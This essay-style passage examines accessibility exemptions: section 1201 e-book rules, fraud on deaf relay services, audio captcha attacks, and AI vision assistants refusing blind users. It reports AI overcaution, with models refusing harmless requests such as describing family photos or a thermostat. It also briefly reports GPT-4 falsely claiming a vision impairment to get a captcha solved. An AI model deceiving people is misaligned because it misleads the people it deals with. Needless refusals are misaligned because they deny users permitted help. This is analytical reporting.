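Programs that remove e-book locks circulate online despite the ban. The exemption protects a blind reader who uses one, but not the person who wrote it. The reader has to get the software from people the law treats as wrongdoers, with no support when it stops working and no assurance that it is free of viruses. Large institutions cope better because they can employ technicians and ask publishers for unlocked files.

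Some of the permanent exemptions in section 1201 do not have this gap. Those for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing each allow people to develop the tools they need, within limits. Congress evidently knew how to legalise the tools as well as the act of breaking a lock, but it did not give the Librarian the power to do so.

An AI law could go wrong in the same way. If it allowed blind people to receive descriptions of faces but left companies liable for producing them, the permission would be of little use.

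### The 2026–27 proceeding

The current exemptions run until October 2027, and the process for replacing them has begun. In August 2026 the American Council of the Blind, the American Foundation for the Blind and the Library Copyright Alliance asked to renew the e-book exemption. In their *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), they wrote that many e-books still have security software that ties them to the reading platform the publisher chose, and that they knew of no industry plans to change this. Publishers still offer only limited audio and braille editions for large parts of their catalogues.

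The petition fills about a page and contains no statistics. It describes eight reviews since 2003 in one paragraph and seven in the next (eight is correct), which suggests that someone updated an old text in a hurry. Thin evidence had almost ended the exemption sixteen years earlier, but these flaws didn't matter because nobody had seriously opposed it in years.

On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The renewals would include the e-book and captioning exemptions, which would then last until October 2030. The remaining exemption, which lets hospitals and independent technicians break locks on medical devices to repair them, must now go through the full process with the proposals for new or wider exemptions. The Office has sorted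 all of these into ten classes. Supporters must comment by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that one of the ten classes concerns captioning. The existing captioning exemption is already on course for renewal, so this class must be about changing or extending it. Gayed also names classes on disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but none on AI.

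The notice mentions AI under an existing exemption that lets researchers at nonprofit universities break locks to analyse large collections of books or films by computer. The Office confirmed to the Association of American Publishers that these researchers may break locks to compile training data for an AI model.

Petitioners who want exemptions for the general public have had less success. Several are asking to copy discs for personal use, in some cases because the digital copy that came with a disc no longer works. The Register has repeatedly declined to recommend such exemptions, as Van der Sar notes in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*. An exemption is far easier to win when it is limited to disabled people and covers a use that courts and Congress have already approved.

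### Permanent exemption or periodic review

In their petition, the blindness organisations point out that the Copyright Office and witnesses in Congress have described the e-book exemption as a candidate for permanent law. The Office itself recommended making it permanent in a 2017 report on section 1201. After eight grants, a ninth review seems unlikely to reveal anything new. The renewal form is short now, but the organisations still have to watch every cycle, and a single well-funded opponent could force them back through the full process.

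The medical repair exemption, for example, lost its automatic renewal eight weeks after the D.C. Circuit, on 1 September 2026, rejected a challenge to it from two industry groups. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that the court treated such repairs as fair use. According to Gayed, the manufacturer Philips, a device makers' association and a group of entertainment trade bodies had filed objections, some with sworn statements from executives. The Office found that this new evidence might cast doubt on the old record. It may still renew the exemption, but the repairers must argue their case again.

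An exemption can also lapse. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew the exemption for unlocking newly bought mobile phones for use on another network, and Congress did not restore it until August 2014. If the e-book exemption lapsed for two years, blind readers would lose access to locked books, and the United States would have trouble showing that it still complied with the Marrakesh Treaty.

The main argument for periodic review is that the e-book exemption improved under it. If Congress had made the 2003 version permanent, the law might still require every edition of a title to be locked before a blind person could legally unlock one. Permanent exemptions do become outdated. One from 1998 lets a nonprofit library break a lock to decide whether to buy the work, and very few libraries have probably needed it since. Review also gives publishers a regular chance to report harm, and their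 silence about the e-book exemption is evidence that it hasn't harmed them.

These arguments support being able to widen an exemption regularly, but not letting it expire. Congress could put the present wording into the statute as a minimum and let the Librarian add to it every three years, which would keep the improvements and remove the risk of a lapse. Only Congress can legalise the tools, which is itself a strong reason to want a statute.

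The official who decides on exemptions may also change. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office, as Mullin (2026) describes in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*. The e-book exemption survived in 2010 because the Librarian of Congress could overrule the Register of Copyrights. If a reform gave the Register the final decision, the Librarian could no longer do that.

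### Why the AI researchers lost

In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. Researchers wanted to test generative models for bias and other harmful output without risking a lawsuit under section 1201. They already had an exemption for good-faith security research, but it covers only the search for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a model that gives racist answers may not have a security flaw.

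The Register accepted that the research was important, but recommended against the exemption because the researchers' difficulties came from the AI companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. A company can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying to provoke bad answers, or limit how many questions that person may ask, without relying on copyright law. An exemption would have removed one possible lawsuit but not these restrictions. The Register suggested that Congress and other agencies were better placed to act.

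The same reasoning applies to a blind man whose AI model will not describe his friends' faces. The blind owner of a locked e-book already has the whole text and needs only the right to unlock it. The man has no such file, because the description he wants does not exist until the model generates it on the company's computer. If he rewords his question until the model answers, he has probably not circumvented anything in the sense of section 1201, so he does not need an exemption from it. If the model keeps refusing, an exemption granted to him cannot make it answer.

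## Have accessibility exemptions been abused?

If an AI company described faces only for blind users, some sighted people would probably claim to be blind. Older arrangements for disabled people give some idea of how often this happens and who does the most damage, though their records vary widely. One large online library of accessible books has found very little piracy, while the US government alleged that fraudsters made up to 95% of the calls one company carried on a telephone service for deaf people.

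The obvious abuser is someone who falsely claims a disability to get what the exemption offers. Intermediaries that serve disabled people, such as libraries and telephone companies, can also cheat, for instance by billing for calls that nobody needed. A publisher, shop or official who dislikes an exemption can interpret it so narrowly that eligible people get nothing from it.

### Leaks of accessible books

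Bookshare, run by the American nonprofit Benetech, is an online library for people whose disabilities keep them from reading print. Section 121 lets it scan almost any book without asking or paying the publisher. A pirate might see it as a source of free digital copies, especially since Bookshare puts no digital locks on them. Capiel (2013) explained in *Social DRM* that Bookshare omits the locks because a conventional lock can't distinguish someone making an illegal copy from someone sending the text to a braille display.

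Bookshare depends instead on knowing who its members are. A professional qualified to assess disabilities must certify each member, according to Benetech's *Upholding The Social Bargain* (2012). Members sign an agreement not to share books with anyone, which Bookshare says includes "others who may have a qualifying print disability". A member who breaks the agreement can lose their subscription and face legal action. The files also contain a message telling anyone who isn't a Bookshare user to erase them, according to Bookshare's *Digital Rights Management*.

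When a member downloads a novel, Bookshare writes the member's name into the file in plain text and hides the same information in the body of the book. It typically stops an account after 100 titles in a month, so nobody can quickly copy the whole collection. Its staff also search the web for leaked copies. If they find one, they use the name to identify the account and suspend it while they get the copy taken down.

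Capiel reported 1.3 million downloads a year and about 10 unauthorised copies found on the web, or one for every 130,000 downloads. Almost all the copies still showed the member's name in plain text, which suggests carelessness, since a deliberate pirate would have tried to delete it. One teacher downloaded a book at home for a pupil and, as a shortcut, put it in a folder on the school's website that anyone could open. By 2012 Benetech had found fewer than five people who knowingly broke the rules, and it expelled them.

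Ineligible enrolment seems to have been a more common problem than leaks. American schools can enrol eligible pupils free, but some listed all their pupils with learning disabilities, most of whom didn't qualify. When a list looked too long, Bookshare asked the school to check it, and about half the time the school shortened it. Benetech attributed this to confusion about the rules. It didn't estimate how many ineligible pupils were enrolled through lists that looked normal.

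The count of leaks is low partly because of how Bookshare looks for them. A web search can find a book on a public site but not one that a member emails to a friend. A skilled pirate could also remove both copies of the name, and the result might look like any other scan. The searches are best at catching people who weren't trying to hide. Still, even if Bookshare missed 99 of every 100 leaks, there would be only about one leak for every 1,300 downloads. The harm from each leak is harder to estimate, because a single leaked bestseller can spread to thousands of people.

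Publishers have reason to watch for leaks, and their behaviour suggests that they weren't alarmed. By 2012 they were supplying more than three quarters of the books Bookshare added each month, as clean digital files. Rights holders had also volunteered permission for nearly half the collection to go to eligible readers abroad, which section 121 did not then allow. Benetech had worked to earn this trust. It consulted the publishers' trade association a year before Bookshare opened, and it promised a society of science fiction writers that it would withdraw any copy with serious errors until it had corrected them.

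The numbers are probably also low because pirates have easier ways to get books. They can use a program to remove the copy protection from an ordinary e-book without needing a certificate of disability.

Bookshare's figures are more than a decade old, and they come from the organisation with the most to lose from a scandal. They also cover only one library, and others protect their books differently. *Technological Protection Measures and the Blind* (2013) describes how the National Library Service, the US government's library for blind and print-disabled readers, locked its books so that they opened only on authorised players. Such locks probably prevent more casual copying than Bookshare's method, but they also tie readers to approved devices. Bookshare's method restricts readers' choice of device less, and it lets people remove the hidden names for some accessibility purposes.

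### Scams on the internet relay

Congress created telephone relay services in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 so that people with hearing or speech disabilities could use the telephone. A deaf caller types a message, and a communications assistant at the relay company reads it aloud to the other person and types back the reply. The relay presents the same difficulty as an accessibility exemption because it reserves for disabled people something that others may want to use, although it is strictly a subsidised service and doesn't lift a ban.

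At first, callers used text telephones on ordinary phone lines, and the relay company could see the number they were calling from. In 2002 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the service, approved a version that worked from any computer with an internet connection. With this version, the assistant received the caller's typed words but nothing that identified the caller.

Criminals soon began using the relay for fraud. The FCC's *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Relay Service And Video Relay Service* (2006) describes a typical scam, in which someone outside the United States uses the relay to call an American shop, orders goods that are easy to resell, pays with a stolen card and has the goods sent abroad. The caller is not deaf, but neither the relay assistant nor the shop can tell, because he is only typing.

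Relay assistants who suspected a fraud could not hang up, because FCC rules forbade them to refuse a call, alter what the caller said or keep a record of the conversation. The FCC had adopted these rules because Congress had promised deaf people a service equivalent to that of hearing people, who can telephone a shop without a phone company employee judging the conversation.

In 2006 the FCC asked whether it should let assistants end suspicious calls. It listed signs of a fraudulent order, such as a caller who offers several card numbers, doesn't negotiate the price and asks little about the goods. But an honest customer may also have few questions, so an assistant who acted on such signs would sometimes cut off a deaf person making a legitimate purchase.

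From late 2008, the FCC required users to register with relay companies, which had to check each user's name and mailing address. It suggested methods such as sending a postcard or looking at identity documents on camera. Users also had to self-certify that they had a medically recognised hearing or speech disability. Consumer groups feared that genuine callers would lose their service during the change, so the FCC told companies to let new users make calls immediately and finish the checks later.

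This "guest user" procedure undid much of the benefit of registration. A scammer could sign up with false details and keep calling until the company rejected them. The Federal Register (2012) records that unverified users continued to make calls for "extended periods of time".

Relay companies had little financial reason to hurry, because a fund supported by telephone customers paid them about $1.30 a minute. In March 2012 the government joined a whistleblower lawsuit against AT&T brought by Constance Lyttle, a former communications assistant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Lawsuit Against AT&T in Telecommunications Relay Services Fraud Case* alleges that the company feared losing its fraudulent traffic once registration became compulsory, so it knowingly chose a registration system that did not check whether users were in the United States. It also alleges that fraudulent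 foreign callers accounted for up to 95% of AT&T's relay volume. AT&T received more than $16 million from the fund for this service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. alleges fraud in AT&T Internet calling service for the deaf* (2012).

No court ruled on these claims. AT&T agreed to pay $18.25 million to end an FCC investigation, including $7 million to reimburse the fund, but admitted no wrongdoing (*FCC says AT&T agrees to $18.25 million settlement*, 2013). It then paid $3.5 million to settle the whistleblower's case (Corporate Crime Reporter, *AT&T to Pay $3.5 Million to Settle False Claims Act Case*). By then the government alleged a somewhat lower share of ineligible calls, as much as 80% between December 2009 and December 2011 (*AT&T Will Pay $3.5 Million to Settle False Claims Act Case*). Both percentages are upper limits for one company, so they don't show how common fraud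 was across internet relay as a whole. But even half of either figure would mean that impostors made a large share of AT&T's relay calls.

The FCC abolished the guest procedure in June 2012. After that, relay companies had to verify new users before carrying any of their calls except those to 911, the American emergency number.

Impostors then abused the emergency exception too. The FCC's *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Relay Service* (2014) reports that callers used the relay for "swatting", reporting a false emergency so that armed police rush to someone's home. The relay company Sprint investigated such calls at the request of the police and found that a very high percentage came from unregistered users, many of whom used internet servers that hid their identity.

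In April 2014 the FCC suspended the exception for a year. It reasoned that people in an emergency use the device they normally use, so a newly registered deaf person was unlikely to make a first relay call to 911. Its evidence was a survey in which 83% of respondents said that being able to reach 911 on their everyday device was very important. The survey is evidence of what people want, not of how many new users had made genuine emergency calls, though the danger to the victims of swatting was probably reason enough to act.

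### Sham calls on the video relay

Video relay lets a deaf person who uses sign language make a call through an interpreter, who watches them on a screen and speaks to the hearing person. Use grew from about 7,000 minutes in January 2002 to more than 3.2 million in January 2006. The service requires skilled interpreters, and by 2009 the fund was paying about $390 an hour for it, five times the rate for typed calls.

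At that price, a relay company could make money from calls that had no purpose. In November 2009 prosecutors unsealed indictments against 26 owners and employees of seven companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Twenty-six Charged in Nationwide Scheme to Defraud the FCC's Video Relay Service*, the defendants made or processed "run calls", which served only to generate billable minutes. CBS News reported that these calls went to recorded radio programmes, podcasts and toll-free numbers, and that nobody interpreted them. One relay company allegedly passed 20 to 25% of its payments to the people who had organised the calls.

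The largest defendant was Viable Communications, a Maryland company. Its owner, John Yeh, and his brother Joseph admitted conspiring from about autumn 2007 to pay people to make fraudulent calls. In 2011 a judge sentenced John to 108 months in prison and Joseph to 55. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland-Based Viable Communications, Its Owner and a Former Executive Sentenced* puts the amount they took at $20 million or more.

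Better checks on callers would not have stopped a scheme like this, because the company itself wanted the false minutes. It could have paid a deaf person with valid papers to call a podcast.

The FCC therefore aimed its 2011 rules mainly at the companies. Relay companies could no longer tie an interpreter's pay to the number of minutes or calls. They had to supply details of every call, keep their records for five years and submit to audits, and a senior executive had to certify the bills under penalty of perjury. The FCC also protected whistleblowers and stopped uncertified firms from running call centres for certified ones. Under these rules, companies were still paid by the minute. In a 2026 order, the FCC gives the rate for large companies as $6.27 a minute for the first million minutes each month, or about $376 an hour, and $3.92 a minute after that.

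Genuine users also sometimes used the video relay for purposes it didn't cover. The FCC heard in the mid-2000s that people in the same room were using it as a free interpreter, although it was only for telephone calls. If a deaf employee and her manager hold a meeting through the relay, for example, she is eligible and needs an interpreter, but her employer has shifted the cost to the nation's telephone customers.

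### What the fraud cost deaf callers

Because scammers had posed as deaf customers, some merchants came to distrust every relay call. Businesses began rejecting calls from genuine users, so deaf customers could lose the ability to order by telephone. The FCC warned that a merchant who accepts telephone orders from hearing callers but refuses relay calls may be breaking disability law.

The FCC's remedies could also delay service for new users. When the FCC ended the guest procedure, consumer groups did not object, but they wanted relay companies to verify each new user within 72 hours. According to the Federal Register, the FCC refused to set a deadline, arguing that companies would move quickly because they could no longer earn anything from a new customer until they had finished the checks.

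Video relay users later had to register in a central database with their full name, address, date of birth and the last four digits of their Social Security number. Hearing people can make telephone calls without giving this information to a federal database. ZVRS, a video relay company, told its customers that it and its competitors had opposed the plan without success. The database is used to confirm users' identities, but it still relies on a signed self-declaration as evidence of disability.

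Verification usually took a few hours but could take longer if the first attempt failed. The relay companies pointed out that a user might then need to telephone someone to get the missing documents. The FCC solved most of this problem in *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2022) by letting new users of video relay, and of a captioned telephone service, make calls for up to two weeks while the checks continue. The company is paid for those calls only if the user passes.

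For the user, the two-week period resembles the old guest procedure, but the company now loses money if it admits an impostor. This is a much better design, and the FCC could have used something like it in 2008. It may still fail users who are deafblind or have several disabilities, because they may find it harder to locate documents. Consumer groups wanted more time for these users. The FCC declined because it had no evidence that they needed it, but said it would reconsider if such evidence appeared.

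The anti-fraud rules of 2011 had also made it hard to use video relay from abroad. Because many suspicious calls came from foreign internet addresses, the FCC stopped paying for calls to the United States from other countries, except for users who registered a trip in advance. A trip could last four weeks at most, so a deaf student on a semester abroad could not rely on the service to call her bank. In 2022 the FCC extended the limit to a year.

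Some users lost their relay company. Sorenson stopped offering the internet relay at the end of July 2013, after the FCC cut the payment rate by 21%. The company blamed the rate, according to AudiologyOnline's *Sorenson to Exit IP Relay Business* (2013), and did not cite registration. When Purple Communications also planned to leave, the National Association of the Deaf warned that the internet relay was the only accessible relay service for many Americans. Fraud may have contributed indirectly, since a service that loses most of its traffic when impostors leave must spread its costs over fewer minutes.

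### Attacks on audio captchas

Some websites try to block bots by asking visitors to pick out the traffic lights in a set of pictures, which also shuts out blind people. Many sites therefore offer an audio version, in which visitors type what they hear in a recording. Anyone can choose the audio version, so an attacker can exploit it without pretending to be blind, by building a program that does better on the recordings than on the pictures.

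In 2017, researchers at the University of Maryland tested such a program on the audio version of reCaptcha, a Google service that hundreds of thousands of websites used. It solved 85% of more than 450 challenges from live sites, taking about five seconds on average, less time than the recording takes to play (*unCaptcha*). Google then replaced the spoken digits with spoken phrases. The researchers updated their program, and The Register's *Google-whisperers beat reCaptcha voice challenge with 90% success rate* (2019) reports that it did slightly better than before. PortSwigger's *‘Spot the bot’ just got harder* notes that the change seems to have made the test easier for software.

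These experiments measured how weak the test was, but they didn't measure how many criminals took advantage of it. A test that software passes nine times out of ten gives little protection by itself, though a site can also look at other evidence, such as how many accounts one visitor has tried to open. If the company makes the recording noisier, some blind people will fail the test too. Researchers have tried to design sounds that people can understand but programs can't transcribe, with mixed results.

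Some captcha services also let disabled people register for a pass, stored in the browser, that skips the puzzle. A pass is more convenient than a recording, but unless the service checks for a disability, a bot's owner can register as easily as a blind person. The service can limit how often each pass works, though a low limit would also stop a blind person who visits many sites in a day.

In 2023 OpenAI reported that during a safety test, its model GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment when it asked him to solve a captcha.

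### Exemptions that fail eligible people

The merchants who hung up on relay calls were protecting themselves from thieves, but deaf customers still lost access. Other restrictions on eligible people are less justified. When a publisher's misleading warning leads a disability office to request permission it does not need, the publisher gains control that copyright law did not give it, and a blind student may wait weeks for her textbook.

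People can interpret an exemption narrowly in good faith. A librarian may misunderstand a commercial availability test, and sometimes the law itself is too narrow, as the American e-book exemption was in 2003. The term "abuse" fits only when someone knows that an exemption applies and obstructs it anyway, which outsiders can seldom prove.

Nobody has counted how often eligible people go without, so there is no figure to compare with Bookshare's ten leaks a year. A leaked book can turn up in a web search with a name in it, but a student who drops a course because her textbook came late leaves no such trace. People who rely on recorded abuse when debating exemptions will therefore hear more about impostors than about eligible people who went without.

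### Which features predict abuse

The services differed in what abusers could gain, whether they could hide, whether software could do the work, and whether anyone earned money from each use.

| Service | Possible gain | Anonymity | Automation | Payment per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshare | A book, often available elsewhere | Low: certified members, names in files | Limited by a monthly cap | Free to schools, with federal funding |
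| Internet relay before mid-2012 | Goods bought with stolen cards | High | Low: a person relayed every call | About $1.30 a minute to the company |
| Video relay, 2007–09 | A share of the billing | Mattered little, since companies took part | Low: the company billed for an interpreter's time | About $390 an hour to the company |
| Audio captcha | Fake accounts and other access to websites | High | High | None |

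Resale value seems to matter most, because without it few people have a reason to cheat. The relay scammers wanted goods they could sell, not the relay service itself. An accessible copy of a novel is worth less to a thief if the novel is easy to find elsewhere, though a rare textbook might be more tempting.

The best evidence about anonymity comes from the two forms of typed relay, the text telephone and the internet version. In both, an assistant read a caller's typed words to a shop, but only the text telephone disclosed the caller's number. The FCC thought this disclosure deterred misuse, and the complaints it described were about the internet version. But it gave no fraud rates for either, and the internet version was also much easier to reach from abroad.

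Intermediaries who are paid per use have a financial reason to ignore impostors, though they are usually best placed to notice them. AT&T's assistants commonly knew that many of their calls were fraudulent, according to the government, but each call brought in money. Automation mainly increases the scale of abuse. A relay scammer needed an assistant's time for every order, while a program that can solve one audio captcha can attempt thousands.

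Four services are too few to show how much each feature contributes, especially since the internet relay combined several. They do suggest where an exemption for AI descriptions would be vulnerable. A program could easily add "I am blind" to a million requests. A company that charges by the request would also earn money from impostors, as AT&T did, although here the impostors themselves would pay.

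What someone could gain by lying to get an exemption would depend on what it allowed. A sighted person gains nothing by lying about their eyesight to learn who is smiling in a photograph they can see. A firm that wanted to sort millions of photographs by people's apparent age might gain from lying, but a limit on the number of requests, like Bookshare's monthly cap, would make that harder. The name of a stranger in a photograph is far more valuable, because a stalker would need only one answer.

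## What do AI refusals withhold from blind and disabled users?

An exemption is worth the risk of impostors only if eligible people lose something substantial without it. In the 2024 diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, which provides the best count of refusals, GPT-4o declined about one in nine answerable questions. It gave false answers twice as often, so refusals were not the participants' biggest problem. But for about a week in September 2023, the app Be My AI would not describe most of its blind testers' photographs of people at all.

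### The Be My AI dispute

In March 2023, Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI, its assistant built on GPT-4, with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people. By September, the group had grown to 16,000 people requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on the risks of the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive from New Zealand and an early tester, used the app in a hotel bathroom to tell the shampoo from the conditioner. By July it had stopped describing people's faces to him, on privacy grounds, the Deccan Herald reported.

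The Be My Eyes app briefly resumed describing faces, according to comments under AppleVis' podcast page *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023). Testers reported the change on 8 September. Three days later, a user named Michael reopened a family portrait of his nephew smiling with a dog in his arms. The app had previously described the picture, including the smile, but now it displayed a message that the picture "may contain sensitive content". He got the same message for a birthday card from his grandmother.

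Redmond, who worked for an Irish organisation for blind people, and his colleagues found that the app had gone from blurring faces to rejecting any image that contained one. But one tester in the AppleVis thread got descriptions of some framed photographs on his wall, though not of similar pictures, and another could not get a description of a graduation ceremony.

Some testers suspected a bug, while others thought OpenAI would now accept only pictures that were already public on the web. One planned to put his private photographs on Dropbox and send the app a public link, but Michael tried this and it didn't work. Redmond describes furious arguments in Facebook groups, where some people blamed Be My Eyes. A few users told the complainers to be grateful for a free app.

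On 18 September Be My Eyes published a statement that sided with the testers. It said that identifying people raised complicated legal issues, but that it was asking only for basic description. Without descriptions, blind people had trouble checking their own appearance or enjoying family photographs. The company could not promise a quick solution and warned that the app might reject some images while the company worked on the problem with OpenAI.

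The next morning Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy, and the app was soon describing faces again. When Redmond asked what had happened, the chief executive confirmed that the face descriptions were working and referred him to the earlier statement.

### Why OpenAI restricted faces

OpenAI published its system card a week after the statement. It had trained the model to refuse three kinds of request about people in pictures:

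- Identity, which includes asking whether two pictures show the same person.
- Sensitive traits, such as age and race.
- "Ungrounded inferences", meaning conclusions that the picture cannot support, such as what job a woman has.

In OpenAI's tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone and every request for an ungrounded inference. OpenAI cited privacy, privacy laws, and the risk of biased answers. An OpenAI researcher told reporters that the model might misidentify someone who is almost famous.

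Some users' experiences support these worries. Redmond once got a person's name from the app without asking for it. A tester on AppleVis posted a description that called a woman "possibly Chinese, Korean, or Japanese" based on her features. But privacy was a poor reason for other refusals. Michael's wife was listening when he asked for more detail about a photograph of her in a bikini, and she laughed when the app cited her privacy as the reason for refusing.

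OpenAI accepted that sighted people get this kind of information just by being in a public place or looking in a mirror. It said it was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone, but did not explain how this would work. This was in effect an accessibility exemption for a single operator. OpenAI left open whether visually impaired people should receive "special consideration" on harder questions, such as whether a model may infer someone's gender or emotions.

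An exemption for one operator does not help people who use other products. In 2024, Meta's glasses still refused to discuss the colour of a blind man's shirt. The app used in that year's diary study had no exemption either.

### What the diary study counted

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recruited their 20 participants through a San Francisco nonprofit for blind people. They were aged 19 to 75, and all had used Be My AI or Seeing AI. The researchers' app worked much like Seeing AI. A participant took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about it. After each use, the app asked participants to rate their satisfaction and trust and to say what they had wanted to know.

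The study produced 551 diary entries, 375 of which included a conversation. Participants asked 626 questions in all. The researchers judged that 549 of these could be answered from the photograph, and they checked how GPT-4o responded to each one.

| GPT-4o's response | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly or wholly false | 122 | 22.2% |
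| Abstained | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question, or a technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

An abstention was any reply in which the app said it could not provide the information. The 59 abstentions may therefore include cases where the model couldn't make something out, as well as refusals for safety or privacy reasons. Twenty-eight were replies to requests to read text, and 15 were replies to requests to identify people or objects.

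The model was also inconsistent about gender, as it was about people's letters. It refused to tell one woman the gender of a person in her picture, but when a man asked "Are there two men in this photo?", it confirmed that there were. It may have been more likely to confirm a user's guess about gender than to identify someone's gender itself.

The model showed a worse inconsistency with text. It mostly abstained when the content seemed sensitive, but still answered confidently when text was unreadable. Of 156 questions about text and graphics, it gave at least partly false answers to 54. Some of the errors were in medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

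False answers can do more harm than refusals because the user may not notice them. One participant asked whether his cheese had any blue mould, and the app said no, but a friend nearby could see the mould. If the app had refused, he would have known to ask the friend. An exemption that stopped the model from ever refusing would not fix these errors, and it would add more if the model guessed instead.

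The 106 visually impaired people questioned for *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) also named inaccuracy as their main problem with AI. The paper's summary of their answers does not mention refusals. Some respondents did want help interpreting facial expressions, which GPT-4o would not give one participant in the diary study.

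The diary study probably undercounts refusals. The 10.8% covers only questions, and privacy filters sometimes ended an exchange before the participant had asked one. Requests to describe people made up less than 1% of entries, and the model declined most of them. Experienced users may have learned not to make such requests. Participants also knew that researchers would read their diaries, which would discourage them from photographing anything embarrassing.

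### Differences between models and between the people pictured

One model's refusal rate is a poor guide to another's. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) gave six models the same pictures and questions. For each of five demographic groups, they generated ten pictures of people in ordinary settings, such as an older man reading in a library. They also wrote ten questions that did not mention race and asked each one ten times per picture, which gave 1,000 answers per group from each model.

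The researchers designed their method to find any unusual behaviour, not only refusals. A program groups the six models' answers to a question by meaning, then gives each model two scores between 0 and 1. The first is high if the model keeps giving the same answer, and the second is high if its answers fall into different groups from the other models' answers. The program multiplies the two scores, and people review any case where the product reaches 0.6. The method found the refusals because a model that keeps refusing while the others answer scores high on both, but it would have missed them if all six models had refused.

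The researchers then counted the refusals for each group:

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2-VL both refused most often when the picture showed an Asian person, and each model's highest and lowest refusal rates differed by about 15 percentage points. The other three models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Each group had only ten pictures, so one odd picture could distort the results, but the gap persisted when the researchers switched to real photographs. A blind person using either Phi-3.5-Vision or Qwen2-VL to describe family photographs might have received more or fewer refusals depending on the family's ethnicity.

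The rates are probably higher than such a person would have encountered. Four of the ten questions asked for impressions or inferences, such as "What kind of personality might this person have?", and a model is right not to guess. The researchers also counted a general warning against judging by appearance as a refusal if the model did not go on to answer. Such warnings made up more than half of Qwen2-VL's refusals. Liao and colleagues report that the gap between groups also appeared on questions only about what was visible, but they do not give separate refusal rates for those questions.

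All six models are old by the standards of 2026, and most are small. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) tested 15 models, some of them newer. They asked each model to describe 200 computer-generated pictures of people, then asked again, suggesting that the person might have a disability. The test is relevant to a blind user who wants a description of a disabled friend, though the prompts did not mention the user's own disability.

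GPT-4o wholly or partly declined about 42% of the time when the suggestion was added. The rate was much lower for three commercial models from 2025, at about 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.17% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06% for Grok 4. Refusals were most common when the suggested disability was developmental or related to mental health.

A low refusal rate sometimes came with unsupported interpretations. The prompts invited speculation, and Claude Haiku 4.5 added interpretations that the picture did not support in 39% of cases, compared with less than 3% for GPT-4o. After Panda and colleagues added an instruction designed to prevent this, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell to 4% and it stopped refusing altogether, but GPT-4o still refused about 41% of the time. A well-written instruction from an operator can therefore greatly improve some models but have little effect on others.

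### Private papers, medicines and thermostats

A refusal to read out a letter may be meant to protect someone's privacy, but the person holding the letter is usually its recipient. If an AI model refuses to read a blind man's tax letter, he has to show it to a neighbour or a volunteer, who then learns what he earns. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues make a similar point about information that blind people would struggle to get from a sighted person without giving up their privacy. About one in six entries in their diary study contained something sensitive, most often in text or in pictures of people.

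A blanket refusal to interpret medical images covers both scans and pill bottle labels, but only the refusal to read labels puts blind patients at a particular disadvantage. OpenAI's medically trained testers found that GPT-4V interpreted scans inconsistently, sometimes answering the same question correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and that it could confuse the patient's left and right. The company concluded that the model was not fit for any medical use. Most sighted people cannot interpret an X-ray either, so refusing to interpret one withholds no more from a blind patient than from anyone else. Refusing to read a pill bottle label withholds information that a sighted patient can read without help.

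Be My Eyes told its users not to rely on the app for prescriptions or allergy checks. Participants in the diary study asked about medicines and doses anyway, even though the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the answers alone. Given how often the model misread text, a refusal may sometimes have been safer than an answer. A better response would read out the label, say how certain the reading is and suggest a way to check it. One participant wanted a similar approach to describing people's appearance, with "at least best-effort estimates with caveats".

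Some refusals protected nobody. Paul Martz, a Be My AI tester, photographed the thermostat in his freezing hotel room and asked how to turn up the heat. He recalled on AppleVis that the app refused, citing a safety constraint. He called a sighted volunteer, who found that the thermostat had raised, arrow-shaped up and down buttons, which the app had not mentioned.

### Sexual images

No study has counted how often models refuse to describe sexual images to blind people, so the evidence is anecdotal. One AppleVis tester reported that the app called a glass sex toy a glass ornament and would not describe its shape. The wrong label is arguably worse than a plain refusal, since it would mislead a blind person who didn't already know what the object was.

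The testers disagreed about whether this mattered. Michael argued that blind adults have as much right to adult content as people who can open a picture and look. Others thought it was a minor drawback of a remarkable free service. Martz feared that one news story about a child using the app to look at an older brother's magazine could lead to restrictions on the whole technology.

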